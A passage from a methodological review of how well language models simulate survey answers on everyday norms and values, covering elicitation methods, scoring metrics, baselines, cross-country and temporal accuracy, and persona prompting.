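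The table shows how much each method improved on plain first-token probabilities, in standard deviations across all the set-ups tested. The last column is explained below.

| Method | Match with individuals | Match with groups | Agreement across formats, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| First token, valid options only | 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
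| Choose one valid option | 1.54 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Write reasoning, then choose | 1.58 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Verbalised distribution | 1.44 | 1.43 | 0.60 |
| Free text, sorted into one option | 1.44 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Free text, turned into a distribution | 1.27 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

Forcing the model to choose one valid option worked well for individuals, and verbalised distributions worked best for groups, but the gains varied widely. Forced choice raised the F1 score by 0.24 and 0.22 in the German elections, which had nine or ten options, but by only 0.015 on the Pew questions, which could be due to chance. The Pew questions use five-point scales and are the closest of the four to a survey of norms, so the choice of method may matter less for norms than the overall averages suggest.

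Having the model reason before answering did little to improve its predictions. Writing out reasons first gave the best individual predictions on the Pew questions but slightly worse ones in all three elections. The two Qwen models with built-in reasoning did not consistently match groups better, and sometimes matched them worse. Reasoning also multiplied the amount of computation. These results may not hold for current models, because the tests used small models from 2024 and 2025 with their default style of reasoning.

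Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities at all. That seems right for the models they tested, which developers had already trained as assistants. Suh and colleagues show the effect of this training by measuring the average distance between a model's distribution of answers and people's, where lower is better. An untuned Llama 2 model scored 0.173 and its chat version 0.308, because the chat version put most of its probability on a single letter such as "A". After training on survey answers, both scored about 0.11, so token probabilities are still a reasonable choice for a model that researchers have trained to produce them.

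### Option order and wording

Ahnert and colleagues tested how stable the answers were by presenting the options as full text or with letters, and in the original or reversed order. The last column of the table reports agreement across these four formats as Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0 if its answers agree only as often as expected by chance. The largest models reached 0.74 when they had to choose one valid option but only 0.27 with first-token probabilities. No method exceeded 0.34 with the smallest models.

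*Beyond Marginal Distributions* found that reversing the answer scale shifted the models' average answer by about 0.20 of the scale's length, because the models tended to favour later options. That is 0.8 of a step on a five-point scale and, relative to scale length, nearly twice the largest change that Eriksson and colleagues found in everyday norms over twenty years. Option order also affects people, but usually only modestly.

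The usual remedy is to reverse the options in half of the runs and convert those answers back to the original scale. This corrects the average but can distort the distribution. If a model always picks the last of five options, half of its converted answers will be 5 and half will be 1. The average is a plausible 3, but the distribution suggests a population split between the two extremes.

Wording causes similar trouble. According to *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026), simulated respondents' answers shift systematically when a prompt changes but its meaning does not. Survey designers have long known that wording affects people's answers too, and they test for it by giving different wordings to random halves of a sample. With a model, researchers can easily try every wording on every question. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for running questionnaires on language models,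 can reverse the options, remove "don't know", swap in synonyms or paraphrase the whole question. Researchers should then report the range of results, because picking the wording that best fits the test data is a way of training on that data.

### The scores

For individual targets, let $y_i$ be person $i$'s answer, $\hat y_i$ the model's prediction and $N$ the number of people. Exact match is the share of predictions that are right, and mean absolute error is the average distance from the true answer:

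$$\text{exact match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i] \qquad\qquad \text{absolute error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\hat y_i - y_i|$$

If a person answered "extremely inappropriate", exact match scores the predictions "somewhat inappropriate" and "extremely appropriate" as equally wrong. Absolute error counts "extremely appropriate" as much worse, but it only works when the options have a natural order.

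For distribution targets, let $p_k$ be the share of people in a cell who choose option $k$ and $q_k$ the model's share. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

It ignores order, which suits a choice between political parties. Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer has to move. With $K$ ordered options it is

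$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |F_p(k) - F_q(k)|$$

where $F(k)$ is the share choosing option $k$ or a lower one. Each term is the amount of probability that has to cross the boundary between option $k$ and the next. The result is in steps on the scale. Dividing it by $K-1$ makes questions with different numbers of options comparable, so readers need to know which version a paper uses.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the shares as ratios:

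$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It becomes infinite if the model gives no probability at all to an answer that somebody chose. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$JSD = \tfrac{1}{2}D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(q\,\|\,m)$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for distributions with no answer in common. Neither divergence accounts for the order of the options.

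The dispersion ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers. A ratio of 1 means the spreads match, and 0 means the model always gives the same answer. Models often score below 1, a problem that needs separate treatment. Because the ratio measures only spread, a model can score 1 even when its average answer differs from people's.

Studies of consensus targets often report a correlation with average ratings. If $h_j$ is people's average rating of item $j$ and $m_j$ is the model's, then

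$$r = \frac{\sum_j (m_j - \bar m)(h_j - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (m_j - \bar m)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j (h_j - \bar h)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages over all items. A model that rates everything two points too high, or makes every difference half as large as it should be, still gets a perfect 1. An absolute error alongside the correlation would reveal both faults.

None of these scores checks directly whether a model gets the differences between groups right. Distinctive profile correlation does. Ma and colleagues take each group's share for each option, subtract the share in the whole population, do the same for the model, and correlate the two sets of differences:

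$$DPC = \operatorname{corr}\big(q_{g,k} - q_{\text{all},k},\; p_{g,k} - p_{\text{all},k}\big)$$

A single correlation covers all questions, groups and options. Suppose 60% of adults accept phone calls on the bus, but 70% of young adults do. A model that estimates 80% and 85% gets both levels wrong but correctly ranks young adults as more accepting. Like any correlation, this one is a poor measure of the size of group differences, because a model that tripled every difference would still score 1.

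### A worked example

Suppose people rate a phone call on the bus on a five-point scale, and 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of them choose options 1 to 5, respectively. Model A always picks option 3. Model B picks each option 20% of the time. Model C picks at random in the same proportions as people, so its answer for a given person is unrelated to the answer that person gave.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C | Better of A and B |
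|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 40% | 20% | 26% | A |
| Mean absolute error | 0.8 | 1.44 | 1.2 | A |
| Error in the average rating | 0 | 0 | 0 | equal |
| Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | B |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | B |
| KL divergence | infinite | 0.14 | 0 | B |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0 | B |
| Dispersion ratio | 0 | 1.29 | 1 | B |

The Wasserstein distance here is the sum of the gaps between people's and the model's running totals of shares, counted from the lowest option. People's running totals at the first four options are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Model A's are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the gaps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the distance is 0.8. Model B's are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so each gap is 0.1 and the distance is 0.4.

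Model A does best on both individual scores but is outperformed on every distribution score. Model C matches the population's distribution of answers exactly but gets fewer individual answers right than Model A, as random answers did with Pew's 75–25 split.

### Which prediction each score favours

These results follow from the scores themselves. Suppose a model knows the true shares $p_k$ in a group but can't tell its members apart, and answers $k$ with probability $q_k$. Its expected exact match is

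$$\sum_k q_k\,p_k$$

This is a weighted average of the shares, so it can't exceed the largest share. The best strategy is therefore to put all the weight on the most common answer.

For absolute error, imagine raising a prediction from $k$ to $k+1$. The error grows by 1 for everyone who answered $k$ or lower, and shrinks by 1 for everyone else. The average error therefore changes by

$$F(k) - \big(1 - F(k)\big) = 2F(k) - 1$$

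Raising the prediction from $k$ reduces the error as long as fewer than half of the people are at $k$ or below, so the best prediction is the median. Random answers can't do better, since their expected error is an average of the errors of fixed answers.

The median and the most common answer are both 3 in the example above, but they can be far apart. If the shares are 35, 10, 15, 20 and 20%, a model scores best on exact match by choosing option 1, the strictest, and on absolute error by choosing option 3. Two researchers who use the same data but different scoring measures could therefore train models that give a passenger quite different advice.

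The log score works on stated probabilities. For each person it takes $-\ln q_k$ for the option that person chose, so lower is better. Its average is

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is the KL divergence, which is never negative. To see this, use the fact that $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$:

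$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k} \le \sum_k p_k\left(\frac{q_k}{p_k} - 1\right) \le 0$$

The sums include only options that somebody chose. The divergence is zero only when $q = p$, so the log score is best on average when the stated distribution is the true one, even though each score is computed from one person's answer. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, has the same property.

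Wasserstein distance is also smallest at the true distribution, but only if researchers pool the respondents' answers before computing it. If they compute it against each person's answer separately, it equals the expected absolute error, and a model minimizes the average of that error by putting all its probability on the median answer.

### What to compare a score with

Suh and colleagues provide two reference points for judging Wasserstein distances on the OpinionQA questions. Uniform guessing, which gives every option the same probability, scores 0.178. To find a realistic best score, they resample the human respondents and measure how far the new sample's answers are from the original ones, which gives 0.031. The best result they got by prompting alone, from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, was 0.138, about a quarter of the way from the guessing score to the resampling score.

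Models can do worse than uniform guessing, even though it is called an upper bound. The chat version of Llama 2 did, with 0.308. The floor also varies between groups. It is 0.013 for people over 65 and 0.043 for people who did not finish high school, probably because the survey included fewer people in the second group. A model can therefore look worse on a small group partly because the human figures are noisier.

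The group-blind distribution, which gives every group the answers of the whole population, is a harder baseline to beat than uniform guessing. Ma and colleagues found that it had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.0071, compared with 0.169 for an untrained Qwen model that received each respondent's profile. Its divergence is low because most groups differ little from the population on most questions. The model did better on distinctive profile correlation, scoring 0.218 compared with −0.001 for the group-blind distribution. A low divergence alone therefore doesn't show that a model captures any differences between groups.

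*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. On questions held out of training, its system had a total variation distance of 0.045, against 0.056 for using the national figure and 0.051 for a conventional statistical model. The system was better, but only by about one percentage point of answers. Its advantage was clearer in predicting the direction in which a group differs from the national figure, with 84% right against 77% for the statistical model. This measure counts a prediction equal to the national figure as half right, so ignoring groups would score 50%.

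For individual predictions, the baseline is guessing the most common answer. People's own consistency sets a rough upper limit, since a model can't be expected to predict answers that people themselves change. Park, Zou and colleagues measured both in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants then answered GSS questions, and answered them again two weeks later. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript into a model's prompt and asked it to answer as that person.

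The first version of the study became known for its figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, not the share of answers the simulations got right. Simulations given only demographic traits already reached about 70% on the same measure. Anthis and colleagues object that the appropriate baseline is unclear, because a model can do much better than chance just by giving the most common answers.

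The revised version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, reports raw figures in response to this objection. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Prediction | Exact match | Divided by own consistency | Progress from commonest answer to own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | – |
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
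| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Anthis and colleagues were right to worry, because giving everyone the most common answer already achieves 75% on the measure that produced the famous figure. But the interviews do add information about individuals, while demographic traits add almost none. The interviews directly answer about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten, even after the researchers removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview.

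The simulations did less well in the same comparison outside the survey. In five economic games for real money, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulations' error was between 0.27 and 0.29, however much information they were given about the person. The error for participants reproducing their own choices was 0.21.

A model can also match people's answers more often than they match their own on a retest. Suppose a passenger is undecided about phone calls and answers "generally OK" 80% of the time. Two of this passenger's answers agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), but a model that always predicts "generally OK" is right 80% of the time. A score above the retest figure therefore would not prove that a model can predict people's answers better than they could themselves.

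### A benchmark of the whole survey process

Most of this work tests multiple-choice answers. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built *AlignSurvey*, a benchmark that also covers the earlier stages of a survey. A model must infer a person's traits from an interview, continue the interview in their voice, predict their attitude with reasons, and answer a structured questionnaire. The core data are 161 interviews and 1,679 questionnaires. Other language models rate the interview replies for naturalness, style and consistency, and the researchers checked these ratings against human judgements.

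When predicting whether a person's attitude was positive, neutral or negative, GPT-4o got 38% right from a profile alone, only slightly better than guessing. Models that Lin and colleagues trained on survey and interview data got 55 to 57% right. The measured effect of training again depended on the score used. An untrained Qwen model with a few examples in its prompt predicted 45% of individual attitudes correctly, and the trained version predicted 57%. But the Wasserstein distance for groups rose from 0.372 to 0.385, which is slightly worse.

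## How well current models match different populations

Before training a model on survey answers, researchers need to know how closely it already matches the people they want it to match. Current models match Americans' everyday norms very closely, but they are much worse at distinguishing one society's norms from another's, even when the prompt is in the local language.

### Everyday norms in the United States

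Strimling and colleagues tested four models on the US ratings described earlier, in which 555 people rated 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus, on a scale from 0 to 9. Each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers asked each model to imagine that people from the United States had rated a scenario, and to estimate their average rating to two decimal places. They asked each model five times about each scenario and averaged its replies.

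The researchers then calculated how far each model's estimates were from people's average ratings, and did the same for each participant's ratings. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any of the 555 participants. Participants could only answer in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' estimates. With rounding, GPT-4.5 beat all but two participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of them, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

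| Model | Average error, in points | Average error after rounding | Participants beaten without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% |

Which model is best depends on the measure. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at putting the scenarios in order, and its estimates explained more of the variance in people's averages (91% compared with 89%). But GPT-5's average error was larger.

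All the models made some large errors. The table shows how far each model was above or below the human average in six of the ten scenarios where GPT-4.5 did worst.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
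| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Running at a football game | 4.55 | +3.22 | +1.14 | +3.30 | +1.97 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

Only GPT-4.5 got waving badly wrong, but many other errors were common to several models. Three of the four rated reading in church too low, and all four rated kissing at the movies too high and mumbling there too low. Over all 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60. Some of this correlation comes from the human data, because an unlucky sample of 40 raters makes every model look wrong in the same direction. But the survey's median standard error of 0.32 points would account for a correlation of only about 0.1, so most of it comes from the models.

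Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and prayers when they rated reading in church, while the models treated it as a private and possibly disruptive activity. They add that mumbling is the most considerate way to talk during a film. They take such errors as a sign that some social knowledge may be hard to learn from text alone. That seems premature, because GPT-5 also learned from text and it rated reading in church too high.

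The claim that models predict average ratings better than nearly everyone needs qualifying, because participants gave their own ratings and were not asked to predict the average. Someone who says they can't stand phone calls on buses has not made a wrong prediction. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings mostly reflect what people believe the shared standard to be, but they accept that a direct test would give people and models the same task.

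Even if every participant was trying to report the shared standard, a single rating is a poor estimate of an average. A standard error of 0.32 with 40 ratings means that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about $0.32 \times \sqrt{40} \approx 2$ points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, one person's rating typically misses the average by about 1.6 points, and the average of $n$ people's ratings misses it by about $1.6/\sqrt{n}$. GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is therefore about what you would get by averaging the ratings of five or six people, and Claude Sonnet 4's 0.87 by averaging three or four. That accuracy is still useful, but it is less surprising than a model beating all 555 participants would suggest.

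A model's estimate is already a kind of average, because many people wrote the text it learned from. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* cites researchers who describe models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing" for this reason.

Knowing what people disapprove of isn't enough to predict how they will react. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) asked 871 raters how observers would and should react to 450 norm violations, such as taking credit for a coworker's work. When the observer was a stranger, 60% of the expected reactions were to do nothing, compared with 38% for acquaintances and 22% for close friends and family.

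Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, expected too much gossip and confrontation from observers. The three commercial models did predict inaction more often when the observer was a stranger. When asked what observers *should* do, the models shifted from gossip to direct confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. Some scenarios had only three raters, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one scenario. An assistant with this bias could correctly tell a passenger that a loud call is rude but wrongly warn that other passengers will complain.

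### Ninety societies

Eriksson and colleagues gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost the same prompt for 150 scenarios in each of the 90 societies in the global survey, naming the society each time. The models answered on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The results depend heavily on whether a model has to rank scenarios within one society or rank societies on one scenario. An example of the first task is judging whether people in Brazil object more to shouting or to singing in a given place, and an example of the second is judging whether people in Brazil or people in Japan object more to singing in that place.

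| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across scenarios, within a society | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Correlation across societies, for one scenario | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| The same, corrected for noise | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Dispersion ratio across scenarios | 1.58 | 1.42 | 1.33 | 1.51 |
| Dispersion ratio across societies | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
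| Average error, in points | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Share of a society's respondents beaten | 55% | 46% | 82% | 58% |

All four models ranked scenarios well and societies badly. Noise in the survey is not the main reason. Eriksson and colleagues split each society's respondents into two halves and compared the halves' averages. From this they estimated that a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of 0.90 across societies. They also corrected for random variation in the models' replies:

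$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R_{\text{survey}} \times R_{\text{model}}}}$$

Here $R$ is reliability, the expected correlation between two independent repeats of the same measurement. The best corrected figure was 0.40, which corresponds to only about a sixth of the variance between societies.

The models understated the differences between societies by more than half but overstated the differences between scenarios by a third or more, so general caution with numbers can't explain the understatement. For example, they exaggerated how much worse shouting is than talking but understated how much societies disagree about either. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack information about these differences or the prompt fails to bring it out. In a check on 30 scenarios, asking directly how appropriate the behaviour is, or using a scale from 0 to 100, left the dispersion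 ratio between 0.41 and 0.55.

The American result is far from holding everywhere, as the last row of the table shows. In the average society, GPT-5 came closer to the mean than 55% of respondents, but the share ranged from 5% to 94% across societies. All four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points, which adds to their errors.

Accuracy across societies varied greatly by behaviour. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was almost the same for the other three models. The models would therefore give a traveller some useful guidance about which societies disapprove of kissing in public, but very little about which disapprove of using a phone.

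The survey also asked some participants what a critic would see as the main problem with each behaviour. The models ranked societies better on behaviours for which participants more often chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense". Eriksson and colleagues found this pattern with GPT-5, preregistered it as a prediction for the other three models, and confirmed it in all of them. One possible reason is that people write more openly about cultural differences over kissing than over newspapers. This explanation is tentative because there were only 15 behaviours, two of which were kissing and flirting.

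Errors tended to be larger in less developed societies. GPT-5's correlation across scenarios was 0.89 in Western societies and 0.78 in African ones. People's ratings in less developed societies varied less from one scenario to the next, so the models' exaggeration led to larger errors there. Once Eriksson and colleagues accounted for this and for how unusual each society's norms were, most or all of the link between development and error disappeared. Models may also know less about poorer countries, but development and the spread of ratings are closely related, so their effects are hard to separate.

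Another measure provides little evidence that models estimate the norms of Western societies most accurately. For each point that a society's norms differed from the world average, GPT-5's estimates differed by 0.25 points in the West and in Africa, 0.28 in Latin America and 0.38 in Asia.

The models showed a clearer Western bias when the prompt named no society. Three of them then gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, while Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. But when these default ratings were compared with the actual survey responses from 90 societies, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest.

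### Opinions and values

Liu and colleagues studied broader opinions with their 144 WVS questions. Without naming a country, they asked eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to state the distribution of answers that humans might give. They compared these distributions with people's answers in 66 countries. Their score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance divided by the length of the scale, so 1 is a perfect match.

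GPT-5 had the highest average score, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. On a ten-point question, its answers would be about 0.9 steps from Americans' and 1.9 from Egyptians'. DeepSeek-R1 comes from a Chinese company, but its answers were not especially close to China's, and its scores varied across countries much as GPT-4's did.

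A high score can just mean that a country is close to the world average, so Liu and colleagues also scored the average human distribution against each country. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as this average did. It matched some rich countries, such as Canada, better than the average did, but most countries worse. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia had high raw scores, but the world average matched them even better. GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the multilingual model Aya-23 didn't beat the average in any country, so a researcher who already has the world average gains nothing by asking one of these three models for a general answer.

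People within a country also differ from one another. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared the answers of ten commercial models with those of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2023–24. They avoided the WVS because models have probably memorised some of its questions and results. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and more educated Europeans. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in how well the models matched respondents as 15 personal characteristics combined, and country and personal characteristics together explained considerably more than either alone.

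Overall scores on the questions that all ten models answered ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. The score measures the distance between a model's most frequent answer and each respondent's answer, so answers near the median score well however widely opinions vary. Claude's higher score therefore doesn't show that its values are more European. Claude Opus 4.7 also refused in 21% of its replies, compared with 5% for GPT-5.5. The comparison excludes eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or specific institutions.

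### The language of the prompt

Most of these tests use English, and models might match a population better when prompted in its own language. Liu and colleagues translated their prompts into eight languages for ten countries, and the match improved in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, switching from English to Chinese raised the average score from 0.812 to 0.837.

For GPT-5, much of the gain from prompting in a country's own language may arise because the language indicates which country the question is about. When the English prompt already named the country, switching to Chinese raised GPT-5's score for China only from 0.895 to 0.898, and switching to German left its score for Germany at 0.913. DeepSeek-R1 still gained about 0.02 in both cases. Spanish helped less, perhaps because it steers a model towards the average of all Spanish-speaking countries.

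Results for everyday norms were similarly modest. Eriksson and colleagues repeated their test in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models' estimates differed more between societies. To check whether these larger differences were accurate, they prompted each model about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. The added differences between countries matched the survey better in two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia made a good test because respondents in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the measured differences between the two, in English or in Arabic.

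Prompting in a country's native language can shift different models' answers in opposite directions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares English and native-language prompts that name the same country. The native language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and had no significant effect on GPT-5.4's. To separate the effect of language from that of country, a study needs several countries per language, as in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, which covers three Arabic-speaking and three Spanish-speaking countries.

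### Which period the answers match

Liu and colleagues also compared models with the last three waves of the WVS. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest wave best. However, the researchers only included countries that the model matched about as well as the world average did in that wave. This selection favours the latest wave, so it may partly explain the finding.

A stricter test is whether models can describe change. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus on 40 countries that the WVS had surveyed at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. It used ten indicators, such as national pride, to place each country on two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a focus on security to a focus on self-expression. The prompts named the country, with or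 without the survey year.

The models placed most countries near their latest position but tended to be several years behind. They captured only part of the real change and showed change in countries whose values had changed little. They also rarely reproduced reversals, in which a country's values turn back. After allowing for sampling error, however, the survey trajectories of 19 of the 40 countries were ambiguous, and only seven countries were candidates for a reversal.

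Models did little better on changes in everyday norms. Eriksson and colleagues asked models for ratings for today and for twenty years ago in 26 societies, and compared the difference with the change between the surveys of 2000–2003 and 2023–24. Always predicting that a behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right for 56% of scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65%, and the other models for 46 to 52%. GPT-5's estimates correlated weakly with the measured change, and the correlation disappeared when the researchers removed the scenarios about headphones.

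### Comparing models fairly

The evidence so far is mixed on whether newer models match human answers better. In the 90-society study, GPT-5.4 had a larger average error than GPT-5. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models answer survey questions as 640 fictional people. GPT-6 Sol's answer shares differed from the human ones by 31 percentage points on average, and those of the much older GPT-4.1-mini differed by 30. DeepSeek-V4.1 came closest, at 23 points. The study ran the models at temperature 0, which tends to exaggerate majorities, so its results may reflect this method as much as the models.

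Differences in settings make models harder to compare. In the 90-society study, Eriksson and colleagues left the reasoning setting at each model's default, so GPT-5 reasoned before every reply and GPT-5.4 never did. They therefore warn against reading their results as a ranking. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, notes that providers' default settings may not be equivalent. A fair comparison uses the same prompt and method of getting an answer for every model, and reports each model's reasoning setting and temperature.

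The questions also have to make sense to people. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, criticise an earlier test that included the scenario "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". They had people rate how confusing each scenario was and found that models agreed with people more on the clear ones. They also found that asking a model to estimate the standard deviation of people's answers, or the share of people giving each answer, captured the range of views better than asking it the same question many times.

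Researchers can easily collect thousands of replies, and this can make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose a score averages over $J$ questions with $m$ replies each, $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of the model's true score between questions, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between replies to the same question. The standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{Jm}}$$

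More replies per question shrink only the second term. With 20 questions, 10 replies each, $\sigma_q = 10$ points and $\sigma_r = 5$ points, the standard error is 2.3 points. Collecting a thousand replies per question would barely change it, but using 80 questions would halve it. A researcher who treated the 200 replies as independent would report 0.8 points, making the result look almost three times as precise as it is.

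Questions can overlap too. In the 90-society study, each behaviour appears in ten scenarios, and a model that misjudges kissing at a party probably misjudges it elsewhere. The 95% interval for GPT-5's dispersion ratio was 0.42 to 0.57 when Eriksson and colleagues resampled scenarios, but widened to 0.38 to 0.62 when they resampled whole behaviours. A better way to compare two models is to take the difference between their scores on each question and calculate the uncertainty of the average difference. This removes the variation caused by some questions being hard for both models.

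Each population also needs its own human baseline. If a model scores 0.90 in one country and 0.85 in another, the gap may only mean that the first country is closer to the world average or had a larger sample. The average-human score that Liu and colleagues calculated for each country accounts for closeness to the world average, and comparing two halves of each country's respondents helps account for sample size. The prompt should also describe the same people as the survey. Most respondents in the 90-society survey were students, so Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students. Its correlation with students' answers across societies was 0.30 with this prompt and 0.28 with the general one.

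Ordinary mistakes can matter more than any of these refinements. The main prompt in the 90-society study lacked a space before each scenario, but adding it changed little. A more serious software fault recorded a rating for only 16% of GPT-5's replies. Recalculating the results from the saved full text of every reply lowered GPT-5's dispersion ratio across societies from 0.58 to 0.49 and raised its correlation from 0.21 to 0.27.

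## Fitting a model by prompt and by supervised training

Current models understate how much societies differ. The easiest way to try to correct this is to change the prompt, which requires no training and works with any model. Supervised training takes more effort and needs survey data, but it can make a small model match people's answers better than a much larger one with a good prompt.

### Telling the model who is answering

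A persona prompt tells the model to answer as someone else, for example "Answer as if you are from Jordan." *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares this with three other prompts. The first contains only the question, in the country's language. The second adds "I am from Jordan", which describes the user but doesn't ask the model to adapt its answer. The third asks for a forecast, "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" The researchers asked four models 101 WVS questions in 13 combinations of language and country.

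They also asked each question in English without naming a country, and measured how far the model's answer was from people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt reduced this distance. A negative number means the prompt increased it.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the local language | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
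| "I am from …" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from …" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from … would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked better than answering as a person in all 13 combinations for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude. It reduced GPT-5.4's distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's result is less certain because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions with the forecasting prompt, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

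For each question and prompt, the researchers compared a single model answer with the whole distribution of people's answers, so no prompt could have reduced these distances to zero where people disagreed. The test therefore shows whether a prompt helps a model find a country's typical answer, but not whether the model reproduces the spread of people's answers.

The gains were large for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They were small for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, where forecasting improved GPT-5.4's score by only 0.010 to 0.025. By topic, GPT-5.4 improved by 0.187 on religion and science, but all four models did less well on trust in institutions and on democracy. For example, GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated trust in institutions among people in India and failed to predict the high trust that people in China reported. This resembles the result for everyday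 norms, where models predicted national differences better for kissing than for newspapers.

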